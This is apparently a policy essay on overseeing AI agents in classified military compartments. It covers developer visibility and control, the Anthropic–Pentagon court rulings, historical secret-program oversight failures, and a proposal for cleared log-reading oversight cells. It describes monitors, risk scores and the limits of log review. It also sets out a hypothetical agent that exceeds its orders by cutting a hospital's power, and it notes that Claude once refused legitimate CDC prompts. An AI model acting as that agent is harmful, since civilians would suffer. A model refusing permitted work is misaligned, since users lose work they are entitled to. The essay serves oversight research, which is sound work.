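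Some missions do need information from several compartments. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, told German that this creates a catch-22, because an assistant with too much information is dangerous and one with too little cannot do its job. For the port mission, the unit could use a separate agent in each compartment and have a person with the right access carry results between them, checking every transfer and stopping any that revealed too much. This would be slow, which is acceptable for a unit that plans its operation days ahead but may not be for a team defending a network against an attack that unfolds in seconds.

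However, confining the agent to the software's sub-compartment would not have kept the hospital's power on, because the agent could still have sent the wrong command to the controller that runs both the radar and the power supply.

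## What the AI developer can see after deployment

People at the company that built the model might also notice when a military agent goes wrong. They know how the model tends to behave, and in ordinary commercial use they can often examine what it did. On a classified network, they can't examine most of what it does. What they can still see depends on contracts that are largely secret, although a lawsuit over one has made some details public.

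A developer can monitor a model if it can see the model's instructions and actions. The developer can control the model if it can change the model's behavior, restrict its use or shut it down. A developer may have either power without the other, and the two pose different risks to a military customer.

### What an air gap removes

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. It runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy that prohibits certain uses.

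The real-time safeguards can alert the developer to a problem that no customer has reported. Suppose a power company's agent cuts the electricity to a hospital while repairing a fault. If the safeguards flagged the command, the developer's staff could look for similar commands from other customers' agents and block them while training a better model. The transcript would usually contain both the agent's instructions and its actions, so staff who could read it could compare the two, which many military reviewers cannot do. A developer with many customers could also recognize a flaw in the model that appeared only once at each of twelve customers.

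Developers don't always notice problems promptly, even when they have the records. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its model had given police a false tip, although the company had the whole transcript.

An air-gapped network has no connection to outside networks, so the developer receives no transcripts or alerts from it and cannot send it a corrected filter or an order to stop. Monitoring software can still run inside the network, where people with access can read the results. The military and its suppliers decide whether anyone oversees the system from inside.

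### Three classified arrangements

In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with a federal appeals court on April 22, Anthropic says it has no access to Claude once the Pentagon deploys it in a classified environment. The company cannot see how people use the model and has no technical means to disable or alter it. It also cannot run classifiers, which are programs that label activity as harmless or suspicious, or probes, which check a model's internal activity for warning signs.

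Anthropic gives the department or one of its main contractors a finished model, a special version of Claude called Claude Gov. The model cannot change on its own, and Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software but has to train a replacement. The department and outside cloud companies test the replacement before the department approves it. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests. Nearly all of its influence therefore comes before deployment.

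As of January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy let the department use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, so Anthropic had to rely on the department to obey them.

Claude Gov has a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and it is unclear who does. A military reviewer could use them to choose which log entries to read, but the scores might not reveal the port agent's mistake. If the monitor scored only the unit's instructions, an order to blind the radar would get the same score whether or not the agent then cut the hospital's power.

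Anthropic can still respond when a customer reports a problem. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this once it found out. But users notice when a model refuses their request, while a unit that considered the power cut a success would see no problem to report.

Anthropic had a reason to play down its control, because the Pentagon had accused it of having too much. The Pentagon, however, had a strong reason to contradict the company and gave the California court no evidence that Anthropic could access a deployed model, so Anthropic's account is more credible than an ordinary company statement. But the account describes a model that the Pentagon has since mostly replaced, and the public knows less about the arrangements for the replacements.

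OpenAI claims a much larger role. According to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, and the company keeps "full discretion" over its safety measures. It runs and updates classifiers so it can verify for itself that the department respects three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. Cleared engineers help the government use the models, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

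The contract language OpenAI has published supports only part of this description. It allows "all lawful purposes" and restricts surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it does not mention classifiers, access to logs or OpenAI's staff. The unpublished parts of the contract may cover these. Outsiders cannot check whether the classifiers are running, what they flag or who reads the alerts. If the models run in a cloud with no outside connection, the alerts presumably stay there too, and only someone with access to that cloud can read them.

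The three limits would not necessarily cover the port agent's mistake, since the agent was on an authorized cyber mission and attacked the wrong target. OpenAI says its safety measures include other principles, so they might still flag an attack on a hospital's electricity. The agreement also excludes some of the most secretive users. OpenAI said in a March 2 update that the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the services without a new agreement.

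Google's terms with the Pentagon are known mainly from press reports. The company confirmed in April that it had extended its Pentagon contract to classified work. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* reports that the department's software can send requests directly to Gemini models on classified networks. It quotes a clause saying the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but describes the wording as advisory. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, citing The Information, reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained that the company "can't veto usage".

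More than 580 Google employees signed a letter urging the company to refuse classified work. The Next Web reports that Google cannot see requests or answers on air-gapped networks, and that the employees considered limits on such work unenforceable. This is plausible because Anthropic describes the same lack of visibility. But the employees wrote the letter before Google confirmed the deal, so they may not have known its terms. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company still opposed using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but this policy doesn't establish whether Google could detect a violation.

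| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the developer see? | Nothing directly, by its own account | Enough to verify its three limits, by its own account | Nothing on air-gapped networks, according to The Next Web |
| What can it change after deployment? | Nothing, though it can offer a new model for approval | Its classifiers and other safety measures, by its own account | Safety settings, reportedly at the government's request |
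| What can outsiders check? | Court filings, which the government did not rebut on this point | The company's description and some contract clauses | Press reports, which quote one clause |

### Whether cleared staff can enter compartments

An AI developer may be unable to see how the military uses its model even if its staff have security clearances. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting Top Secret clearances to the company's facilities and personnel, but Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude.

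OpenAI does not say how many cleared researchers it has, or whether any of them are read in to special access programs. Being "in the loop" could mean that they read flagged requests from real missions, or it could mean something much more limited. OpenAI says they will "help improve systems over time", which they could do by studying general faults without learning about any mission.

An OpenAI researcher who wanted to read the port agent's log would need the same nomination and approval as the veteran auditor. An engineer who helped the unit set up its agent might get approval easily, because the unit would need her help, but she would then be checking her own work. A safety researcher would have to persuade the approving official that the program needed another overseer.

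Suppose a model runs in 50 compartments and its developer has six cleared researchers, each read in to five compartments. They can cover at most 30, with one researcher in each, which leaves 20 with none. If the developer wanted two researchers to check every serious case, it could cover at most 15.

A researcher who found a fault would also have trouble getting it fixed. She could not describe the mission to the uncleared colleagues who train the model, so she would have to reproduce the fault in an invented example that revealed nothing classified. She would also be reporting a defect in her employer's product to one of its largest customers. Still, if OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon has already accepted the idea of company safety researchers working on classified deployments, which could be a basis for a standing oversight team.

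### The supplier as a security risk

The Pentagon objected to Anthropic on the grounds that a supplier with power over a model in use is a danger. In a memo of March 2, the Pentagon's Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He called the model a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He later told the court that Anthropic had suggested at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits.

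In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) warns of "operational uncertainty" when the military depends on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

This is a serious objection. If the port agent refused to continue halfway through its mission, the radar might come back on with the convoy in range, and the commander could not wait for a company to respond. Enemies could also try to steal the means of using a remote shutdown switch.

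Letting the developer monitor the port agent creates a different danger. A company that received the agent's full transcripts would hold the intercepts, the secret software and the orders in one place, where a single spy on its staff might reach all three. This risk would remain even if the company could not alter the model. The military therefore has good reason to keep full transcripts from a developer, even one it trusts completely.

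But in the California case, Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, writing that the company "undisputedly lacks any such access". The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. The department tests each new model on scenarios that resemble its intended uses, and it gave the court no evidence that these tests would miss a hidden change. Tests probably can't rule out a well-concealed backdoor in any supplier's model, not just Anthropic's.

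### Two rulings on Anthropic

Defense Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts on March 9. The outcomes differed largely because the laws define the risk differently.

The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27 Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The other designation remained in force, and in early September Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic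 remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had already declined to suspend that second designation while it considered the case. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

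On September 25 the court ruled for the government by two votes to one. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) explains that the law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a technology's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this whenever it deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, even though it does so openly and with "noble intentions". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his conclusion that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defense system might "fail to engage".

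Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wanted to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the ruling would let the Secretary threaten any contractor who refused his demands. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California decision, because the statute it was applying does not require a bad motive, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

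The majority's reasoning, as these outlets quote it, concerns what Anthropic does in training, so it is compatible with Anthropic's claim that it cannot watch or alter Claude afterwards. A developer that can no longer do either can still influence a mission through refusals it trained into the model months earlier.

The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but does not ban it from the rest of the government. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later,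 *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the court's record made a rehearing likely. The September ruling still stood then.

### Watching without controlling

The September ruling's reported reasoning gives developers an incentive not to restrict lawful military uses, but it doesn't stop them from helping to review what their models do. The Pentagon could let a developer's cleared researchers read logs inside the classified network without letting them block anything. Claude Gov's monitor already works partly this way. Giving a few read-in Anthropic staff access to the monitor's risk scores would have let the company watch for problems without giving it a veto.

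A researcher who couldn't intervene could only warn the unit, and if she noticed the power cut an hour after it happened, her warning would come too late to prevent it. But the developer doesn't need to be able to shut down the model, because the unit could stop its own copy, on the researcher's advice if there was time. The commander would keep control of the mission.

Developers may still hesitate to ask questions about what they see. In his memo, Michael held it against Anthropic that its leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. An Anthropic executive had raised the matter with a company that supplied software to the department. RedState reports that, according to news stories Anthropic put in the court record, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department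 that the company had no objection to the use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it. The appeals court nevertheless cited a dispute over an overseas operation as one reason for the department's uncertainty about Claude. A developer that read mission logs would find many more things to ask about, so one that wanted to keep its contracts might choose not to read them.

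OpenAI's agreement is evidence against this gloomy view. The company announced it within about a day of Hegseth's order against Anthropic, and claimed more power over its deployed models than Anthropic had. The Pentagon may therefore accept a developer's classifiers and safety researchers as long as the developer agrees to all lawful uses. But OpenAI may have less power in practice than it claims. If its classifiers blocked a lawful mission, the appeals court's broad reading of "manipulate" might well apply to OpenAI.

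A developer can also help without seeing anything secret. If Anthropic or OpenAI found a fault in a commercial model, it could describe the fault to the Pentagon, which could then test the copies and search the logs inside its compartments for the same behavior. This would work best for faults that the commercial and military versions share. Claude Gov's training and safeguards differ from the commercial model's, and a fault that appears only in military work, such as a readiness to cut a hospital's power to blind a radar, might never show up in ordinary customers' use.

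## What short access lists did to oversight of secret programs run by people

The US government ran secret programs with short access lists for decades before it had AI agents, and some went badly wrong. Official investigations of three of them describe who had access, who did not, and whether the access limits were to blame. Their findings test two premises in the argument about agents: that access rules limit who can see what a program does, and that this leaves too few people to catch mistakes.

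### The A-12 and the analysts who could not see its figures

The A-12 was a Navy project to build a carrier-based stealth bomber, and it was a special access program (SAP) from the beginning. In January 1988 the Navy signed a development contract with General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas. The companies had to pay any costs above $4.777 billion.

In *The A-12 Cost Overrun*, Abba (2026) describes working in a Pentagon office that routinely checked the costs of large contracts but could not check the A-12's because the program was classified. Yet the Navy sent the contractors' cost reports every quarter to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where staff kept them under special access procedures, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991).

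On March 26, 1990, during a review of four major aircraft programs, the head of Abba's office, Gary Christle, got permission to see the reports. He compared the figures with those of earlier aircraft at similar stages. Within a day or two he concluded that the contract would exceed its ceiling by at least $1 billion. He later said the evidence was easy to see.

But people who already had access had also seen signs of trouble. In July 1989 a Navy cost analyst calculated that the contract could run $200 million over its ceiling. The program manager replaced her estimate with a lower one in his reports to superiors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991). That October, the Pentagon comptroller's staff drafted a warning of a $500 million overrun. The warning never reached the Deputy Secretary of Defense, because the Navy Secretary and the Pentagon's acquisition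 chief, John Betti, disagreed with it.

Christle's warning had little more effect. Betti heard it on April 4 but trusted the assurances of the Navy and the contractors, because he considered Christle a "new kid on the block" on the A-12. Aides mentioned the overrun to Defense Secretary Dick Cheney without stressing it, and on April 26 he told Congress that the program would continue. On May 31 the Navy ordered six aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day the contractors admitted that they would exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb. The Navy cancelled the contract in January 1991, after spending just over $3 billion on the A-12, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1991).

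Investigators put most of the blame on people who had access. The Navy's inquiry concluded that existing controls could have revealed the problems if officials had used them properly. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the Navy Secretary blamed "errors of judgment" in the program's chain of supervision, not the procurement system. He was responsible for that system, so this explanation suited him. But the inquiry also recommended fixing any gaps in oversight that security requirements had caused, according to Abba, whose boss drafted the parts on cost.

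In January 1990, security rules required government cost analysts visiting the General Dynamics plant in Fort Worth to hand their notes on the company's performance to the company for a security review. The company lost one set, then decided that the missing notes had contained nothing classified. After learning of this, the Department of Defense Inspector General recommended that Defense Secretary Cheney look at oversight of special access programs in general.

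The access limits probably delayed Christle's warning by about eight months, since the Navy's analyst had seen the trend by July 1989. They may also have made the warning easier to dismiss, because Betti doubted Christle for being new to the program, and the limits had kept him out until then. Still, earlier access might have changed nothing, since senior officials readily dismissed the other warnings.

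### Surveillance that one lawyer reviewed

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept international phone calls and internet messages, including those of Americans, without a court order. He renewed the authorization every 30 to 60 days for more than five years. In 2008 Congress ordered a review by the watchdogs of the agencies involved, the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies.)

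The White House kept the list of people with access short. David Addington, an aide to Vice President Cheney, could personally decide who in the administration joined it, according to WBUR (2009). The public version of the inspectors general's findings, the *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program* (2009), gives some details:

- At the NSA, the director, Michael Hayden, gathered 80 to 90 people to explain what the president had authorized.
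- In the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on what the law allows, John Yoo was the only lawyer working on the program until he left in May 2003.
- On the court that normally approves this kind of surveillance, only the presiding judge knew about the program between January 2002 and January 2006.
- In Congress, the first briefing went to the four leaders of the two intelligence committees.

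Yoo's legal memos left out important cases and laws and did not go through the office's usual peer review, according to the National Security Archive's *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009). After Yoo left, the White House gave another Justice Department official, Patrick Philbin, access to the program. By early 2004 the department had concluded that the law did not support parts of it. Several senior Justice Department and FBI officials nearly resigned that March over the department's dispute with the White House.

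In this case the investigators did blame the access limits. The Justice Department's inspector general found that "overly restrictive" limits had kept the department from properly reviewing the program's legality in its earliest phase. The joint report called the reliance on one lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps*. Prosecutors may also have to give defendants evidence that helps their case, and some of that evidence could have come from the program. But no lawyer who handled terrorism prosecutions had access until mid-2004, so the department lacked advice from the people best able to identify this problem. ODNI's own overseers also got access too late to do their job fully.

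This case is the strongest historical evidence that a short access list can disable oversight. One lawyer approved the program, and his department found serious flaws in his analysis once a handful of other lawyers could read it.

Oversight of the NSA's daily work seems to have gone better. The agency's inspector general, who was inside the compartment, tested a sample of files to see whether the evidence supported the choice of each target. Reviewers discussed unclear cases with the analysts, and the inspector general found no evidence of intentional misuse. Reviewing an agent is more like this work than like Yoo's, because it involves comparing individual actions with what the orders allowed. The NSA reviews suggest that a few insiders can do this competently, although finding no intentional misuse does not rule out honest mistakes like the power cut at the port.

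The members of Congress who had access do not appear to have slowed the program. Hayden told investigators that nobody at the briefings ever suggested stopping it, though this is his own account. Most of the briefings also came after newspapers revealed the surveillance in December 2005. The NSA counted about 49 briefings for members and staff up to January 2007, with only 17 in the four years before the newspaper reports and about 32 in the 13 months after.

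### A nuclear rocket that 100 people knew about

In 1987 the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), which ran the Reagan administration's missile defense project, began developing a nuclear-powered rocket to intercept missiles. It made the project a special access program (SAP) called Timber Wind and budgeted about $139 million for it over five years. Only 100 people knew that SDIO had started it, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *The TIMBER WIND Special Access Program* (1992). Twelve of them came from the Department of Energy, whose laboratories employed many of the government's nuclear experts.

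SDIO expected to have a working propulsion system in three to five years, but experts in the field estimated that the technology would take 17. Within a year of the start, plans for a test flight had slipped by at least two years. The inspector general concluded that the secrecy had limited debate about the rocket's feasibility, safety and cost. Specialists outside the program could have challenged the schedule, though the audit does not establish that a wider debate would have changed it.

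The auditors also found that SDIO had not adequately justified making the project a SAP. The reactor technology had appeared in public studies for decades, and the government already had a separate system for protecting nuclear secrets. Officials told the auditors that managers had closely examined the need for special access, but when the auditors asked for the documents, they said none existed.

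But the small group did some things well. The auditors found no illegal or improper tests. The Department of Energy supervised the laboratory work and ordered a review when one experiment on the nuclear fuel produced unexplained results. Three congressional staff members had access, and committees held several hearings. The auditors rejected a claim that the Pentagon had failed to keep Congress informed. The officials in charge disputed the audit's main findings, and the inspector general withdrew a draft conclusion that the program might have broken the Atomic Energy Act.

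The audit began after someone with access leaked the program to Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who was not authorized to know about it. Aftergood complained to the inspector general in September 1991.

By then the official channels had already produced a result, though slowly. In 1988 Congress had ordered a review by the Defense Science Board, a panel of expert advisers. In January 1991 the board recommended removing the special access restrictions so that people could openly debate the technology and its safety, and that May SDIO decided to remove them. Officials still continued to hide SDIO's link to the technology. The inspector general concluded that they did this to avoid embarrassment over the leak, and the rules on classification prohibited hiding information for that reason.

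### Secret successes and open failures

Some programs have done very well with a short access list. The Air Force developed and fielded the F-117 stealth fighter in about four years, in great secrecy, while the Secretary of Defense and his office supervised the program directly. In *Application of F-117 Acquisition Strategy to Other Programs*, Smith, Shulman and Leonard (1996) studied whether ordinary programs could copy its methods, and thought it unlikely that anyone could fully recreate its circumstances.

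The F-117 and the A-12 were both secret stealth aircraft, so secrecy cannot explain why one succeeded and the other failed. Senior officials took a close interest in the F-117, while those responsible for the A-12 kept accepting assurances that it was on track. This suggests that a few attentive overseers with the power to act can be more useful than many who lack the time and authority. However, a Secretary of Defense can easily tell whether an aircraft flies, but would be much less likely to notice a power cut that looked like part of a successful mission.

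Many ordinary programs also fail. GAO (2026) reports that the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programs since 1990 have wasted billions of dollars, often without producing anything troops could use. One of its examples is a program that wasn't secret, an augmented-reality headset for soldiers. The Army has tried to buy one three times and still has no operational version. The A-12's overrun is weak evidence against secrecy, because large overruns are also common in programs that aren't secret.

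Giving many people access can also cause harm. Jack Teixeira, a junior airman, maintained computers on a network for Top Secret intelligence, and the job allowed him to read what was on it. According to the U.S. Air Force (2023), the FBI believes he began posting classified information in an online chat group as early as February 2022. He allegedly retyped it at first and began posting photos around January 2023. Supervision did not stop him for at least 11 months. If access had been limited by compartment, he would have had much less to post.

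### The failures outsiders do not know about

Historical cases cannot show how often short access lists cause failures, because outsiders know mainly about secret programs that someone exposed, investigated or chose to celebrate. Limiting access may cause more failures and also make it less likely that anyone hears about them.

| | Ordinary programs | Programs with short lists |
|---|---|---|
| Number of programs | 100 | 100 |
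| Programs that fail badly | 10 | 20 |
| Chance that outsiders learn of a failure | 40% | 20% |
| Failures that outsiders know about | 4 | 4 |

An outsider who counted known failures would conclude that the two kinds of program were equally reliable, even though one fails twice as often. But the known cases may also make short lists look worse than they are, because a secret program that works well and stays secret leaves no public record.

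GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992) came close to the kind of review that would help, one covering many programs whether or not anyone had exposed them. GAO studied how the Pentagon set up and oversaw SAPs, after Congress had complained for years that the department was withholding information lawmakers needed. It found that the department had established the programs properly and that oversight was increasing. Timber Wind was among the programs under review, so GAO and the inspector general seem to have reached different conclusions about similar paperwork. But even perfect paperwork doesn't rule out serious mistakes, and no public study appears to compare how often they occur in secret and ordinary programs.

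The three cases are therefore better evidence of how access limits can weaken oversight than of how often they do. Such limits can leave a decision to one poorly informed reviewer, as with the surveillance program. They can keep out specialists who would spot a problem quickly, as with the A-12. They can also shield an optimistic plan from criticism, as with Timber Wind. Any of these problems could occur in a program that uses AI agents.

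These cases are an imperfect parallel for AI agents, because the worst failures were decisions by senior officials, such as whether to trust a contractor or which lawyer to consult. An agent's mistakes would mostly occur in the work itself, which the NSA's inspector general and the Department of Energy seem to have overseen reasonably well. But they were overseeing people, who can explain themselves and work slowly enough for others to keep up.

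### Fewer witnesses and better records

In all three cases, people with access objected to what they saw. Analysts warned about the A-12's costs, Justice Department lawyers challenged the surveillance, and somebody told Aftergood about Timber Wind. If agents take over much of a secret program's work, fewer people will be in a position to object.

If 20 people see a wrong act and each has an independent 5% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If agents that never object replace 16 of the 20, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Real people influence one another, so the true numbers would differ, but the chance would still fall.

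A shorter list makes leaks less likely, but some leaks help overseers. The person who told Aftergood about Timber Wind broke the rules and prompted an official audit.

How much this matters depends on whose jobs the agents take. Most of the known objectors were lawyers and cost analysts, whose job was to judge what others were doing. A unit that used agents to run its software but kept its lawyers might lose few such people. But agents can also sort through reports and compare figures, which is how Christle found the overrun. People who do routine work can catch problems too. A human operator about to cut the port's power might have noticed that the line also served a hospital and asked his commander about it.

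Developers could train agents to report orders or results that look wrong. But the report would normally go to the unit using the agent, which could ignore it. An agent cannot threaten to resign the way the officials nearly did in 2004.

On the other hand, people are unreliable as a source of evidence. The Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI conducted about 200 interviews, but six important figures, including Addington and Yoo, declined or did not respond. On the A-12, officials passed information by word of mouth instead of in writing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and one Pentagon employee put aside a report about possible delays and forgot it. A complete action log would contain a record of every action, and investigators could read it years later without anyone's cooperation.

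Even a perfect log would leave out much of what investigators wanted to know in these cases. It would not show why Addington kept particular lawyers out or why Betti trusted the contractors, because people made those decisions among themselves. If a commander told an agent to ignore the hospital, the log would contain the order but not the conversation that led to it.

A witness can also start an investigation, but a log is useful only if the right person reads it, as with the A-12's cost reports. Replacing people with agents is therefore likely to make wrong acts harder to discover, though easier to reconstruct once they are found.

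Armed forces could make up for the lost witnesses by assigning someone to read the logs routinely. That person would need access from the start, because a reviewer who arrives only after trouble begins may get the same reception as Christle.

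## Cleared oversight cells

A cleared oversight cell would be a small standing team that reads the logs of AI agents inside compartments. Its members' jobs would give them access, so nobody on the mission would have to nominate them. They would inspect agents in many compartments and report to someone outside the mission's chain of command. On the morning after the port mission, a member could have compared the agent's log with its orders, seen that the agent had cut the power supply the orders protected, and started asking questions.

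Legal scholars and members of Congress have proposed arrangements close to this kind of cell, and the Department of Defense already has many of its parts. But no public source appears to propose one for AI agents in exactly this form, or to describe one in operation.

### How a cell would differ from existing overseers

The department's inspector general comes closest to such a cell, with a broad right to see records and independence from commanders. But an inspector general mostly investigates complaints or audits a chosen subject, whereas a cell would read logs every week, even if no one had complained. The Pentagon could put the cell inside the inspector general's office to avoid creating a new office. However, the cell would also advise units on whether a faulty agent was safe to use again, and an inspector general who had given that advice could not later audit it impartially.

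Members of an oversight cell should have no stake in the mission or the model. A program's own security staff already have access to the compartment, but they look mainly for leaks and intruders, and they work for the people who run the program. A developer's cleared employees, such as the researchers OpenAI describes, know the model best, but they would be reporting faults in their employer's product.

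The existing team closest to a cleared oversight cell is the "dedicated cadre" for security, audit, compliance and cybersecurity that the Department of Defense requires for special access programs (SAPs). The 2024 instruction that requires it does not mention AI agents or explain what the audits cover, but people who already audit SAPs could learn to read agent logs.

Cleared oversight cells may lack independence because their staff work for the officials who run or oversee the special access programs (SAPs). Five officials have the oversight role, which includes making sure that work inside a SAP stays within its approved scope. Four are under secretaries of defense who also manage SAPs, so they oversee some of their own programs, although the Defense Department's SAP instruction tells them to coordinate with the other overseers when they do. The fifth, the director of the SAP central office,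 answers to the Deputy Secretary of Defense and manages no SAPs under the instruction. A cell would probably fit best in that office.

### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former legal adviser at the National Security Council, has made the best-known case for stronger oversight of secret military AI. She summarized her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*, in a Just Security essay of the same title. One black box is government secrecy, which keeps outsiders from seeing national security decisions. The other is AI, because even a system's programmers often cannot tell why it made a recommendation. When officials use AI in secret, overseers face both obstacles, and the officials may not fully understand their own decisions.

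Deeks argues that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink, without assuming that officials act in bad faith. She also argues that people with different missions and perspectives help to counter both problems, which is a good reason to draw a cell's members from outside the program they inspect.

Most of Deeks's proposals concern Congress. It could pass a framework law for high-risk national security AI, modeled on the law that governs covert action. Failing that, it could require regular reports on how agencies use AI, or create a joint committee on AI with a permanent expert staff. Deeks also wants several executive branch agencies to review high-risk AI tools together, as earlier administrations did for targeted killings.

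These measures would help Congress and senior officials decide which uses of AI to allow. They would not have caught the power cut, because the agent was an approved tool on an approved mission. The second black box also matters less in that case, because a reviewer does not need to understand the model's inner workings to see that it attacked something its orders protected. But the reviewer does need access across compartments, which divide even the people already inside the first box.

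Patel (2025) notes in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, that laws on covert action and war powers require the president to tell Congress about specific actions. But AI systems may run continuously in the background, so Congress would have to decide which of their many outputs it wanted to hear about. A cell could help by reading the logs and reducing them to a short list of incidents.

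Deeks comes closest to proposing a cell by suggesting an expert oversight board, possibly modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That board sits within the executive branch but is independent and has access to classified information. Patel, who co-directs the Brennan Center's national security program, discusses the proposal and calls this type of oversight "critical". She thinks the existing board would need a much broader mission and more resources to do it for AI. Neither proposes a team that reads agents' logs across compartments, but a board of this kind could appoint such a team or receive its reports.

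### Choosing members and letting them in

The Deputy Secretary of Defense would be a better choice than the unit's commander to appoint the cell's members, because members chosen by the commander would owe their jobs to a person they might have to criticize. The Deputy Secretary could appoint members for fixed terms and avoid assigning anyone to inspect the service they came from or expect to return to.

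The Deputy Secretary also approves the yearly list of posts whose holders may access all of the department's SAPs, and so could add the cell's posts to it. Nomination would work badly, because the unit under inspection could decline to nominate anyone. Cell members would still need separate approval to see the port mission's intercepted calls.

Placing the cell in the SAP central office would also preserve its access to closed programs. When the department closes a SAP, it may archive the program's secrets under their old protections. It then ends access for everyone who had it through a higher tier, and only the central office and the other SAP offices responsible for the program keep theirs. A cell outside these offices would need new approval to search a closed program's logs for earlier signs of a fault.

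Each reviewer would ideally understand both agents and missions, but few people do. The cell could instead pair an experienced military operator or auditor with someone who knows how agents fail.

The obvious danger is espionage, since a member who could enter every compartment would be a valuable recruit for a foreign intelligence service. But not every member needs that much access. Suppose eight people oversee four missions with three compartments each. If two members are assigned to each mission and can enter only its compartments, a spy in the cell could betray three compartments instead of twelve.

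The table compares this with two alternatives, at the earlier illustrative odds of one in a thousand per person per year.

| Arrangement | People added | Yearly chance that at least one leaks | Compartments one person can expose | Average compartments exposed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight members, all with access to all twelve | 8 | 0.8% | 12 | 0.096 |
| Four pairs, each with access to one mission's three | 8 | 0.8% | 3 | 0.024 |
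| Two extra reviewers for each compartment | 24 | 2.4% | 1 | 0.024 |

Working in pairs cuts the average loss to a quarter of what it would be if every member could enter every compartment. It carries the same average risk as adding two reviewers to each compartment, but needs a third as many people. The actual risk would be higher, because spies would take a special interest in the cell. The cell could reduce the damage by reading logs where they are stored and never copying them into its own archive. Members could also accept more frequent polygraphs than the department's rules require.

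### What eight people could read

In the earlier example, an average of 0.4 people were allowed to read an agent's whole log. Assigning pairs by mission would raise that number to at least two, and neither member of the pair would be using the agent.

They could not read much of it unaided. If each of the twelve compartments has an agent as busy as the port agent, a pair receives 60,000 new entries each day and has time to read 300. If software flags 1.9% of the entries, as in the earlier example, the pair has 1,140 to choose from. The next table shows the pair's chance of catching a wrong act, assuming that the software flags every telltale entry and the pair picks at random from the flagged entries.

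| What the pair reads from | Share read | Ten telltale entries, all recognizable | Ten entries, half recognized | One entry, recognizable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full logs | 0.5% | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Flagged entries only | 26% | 95% | 76% | 26% |

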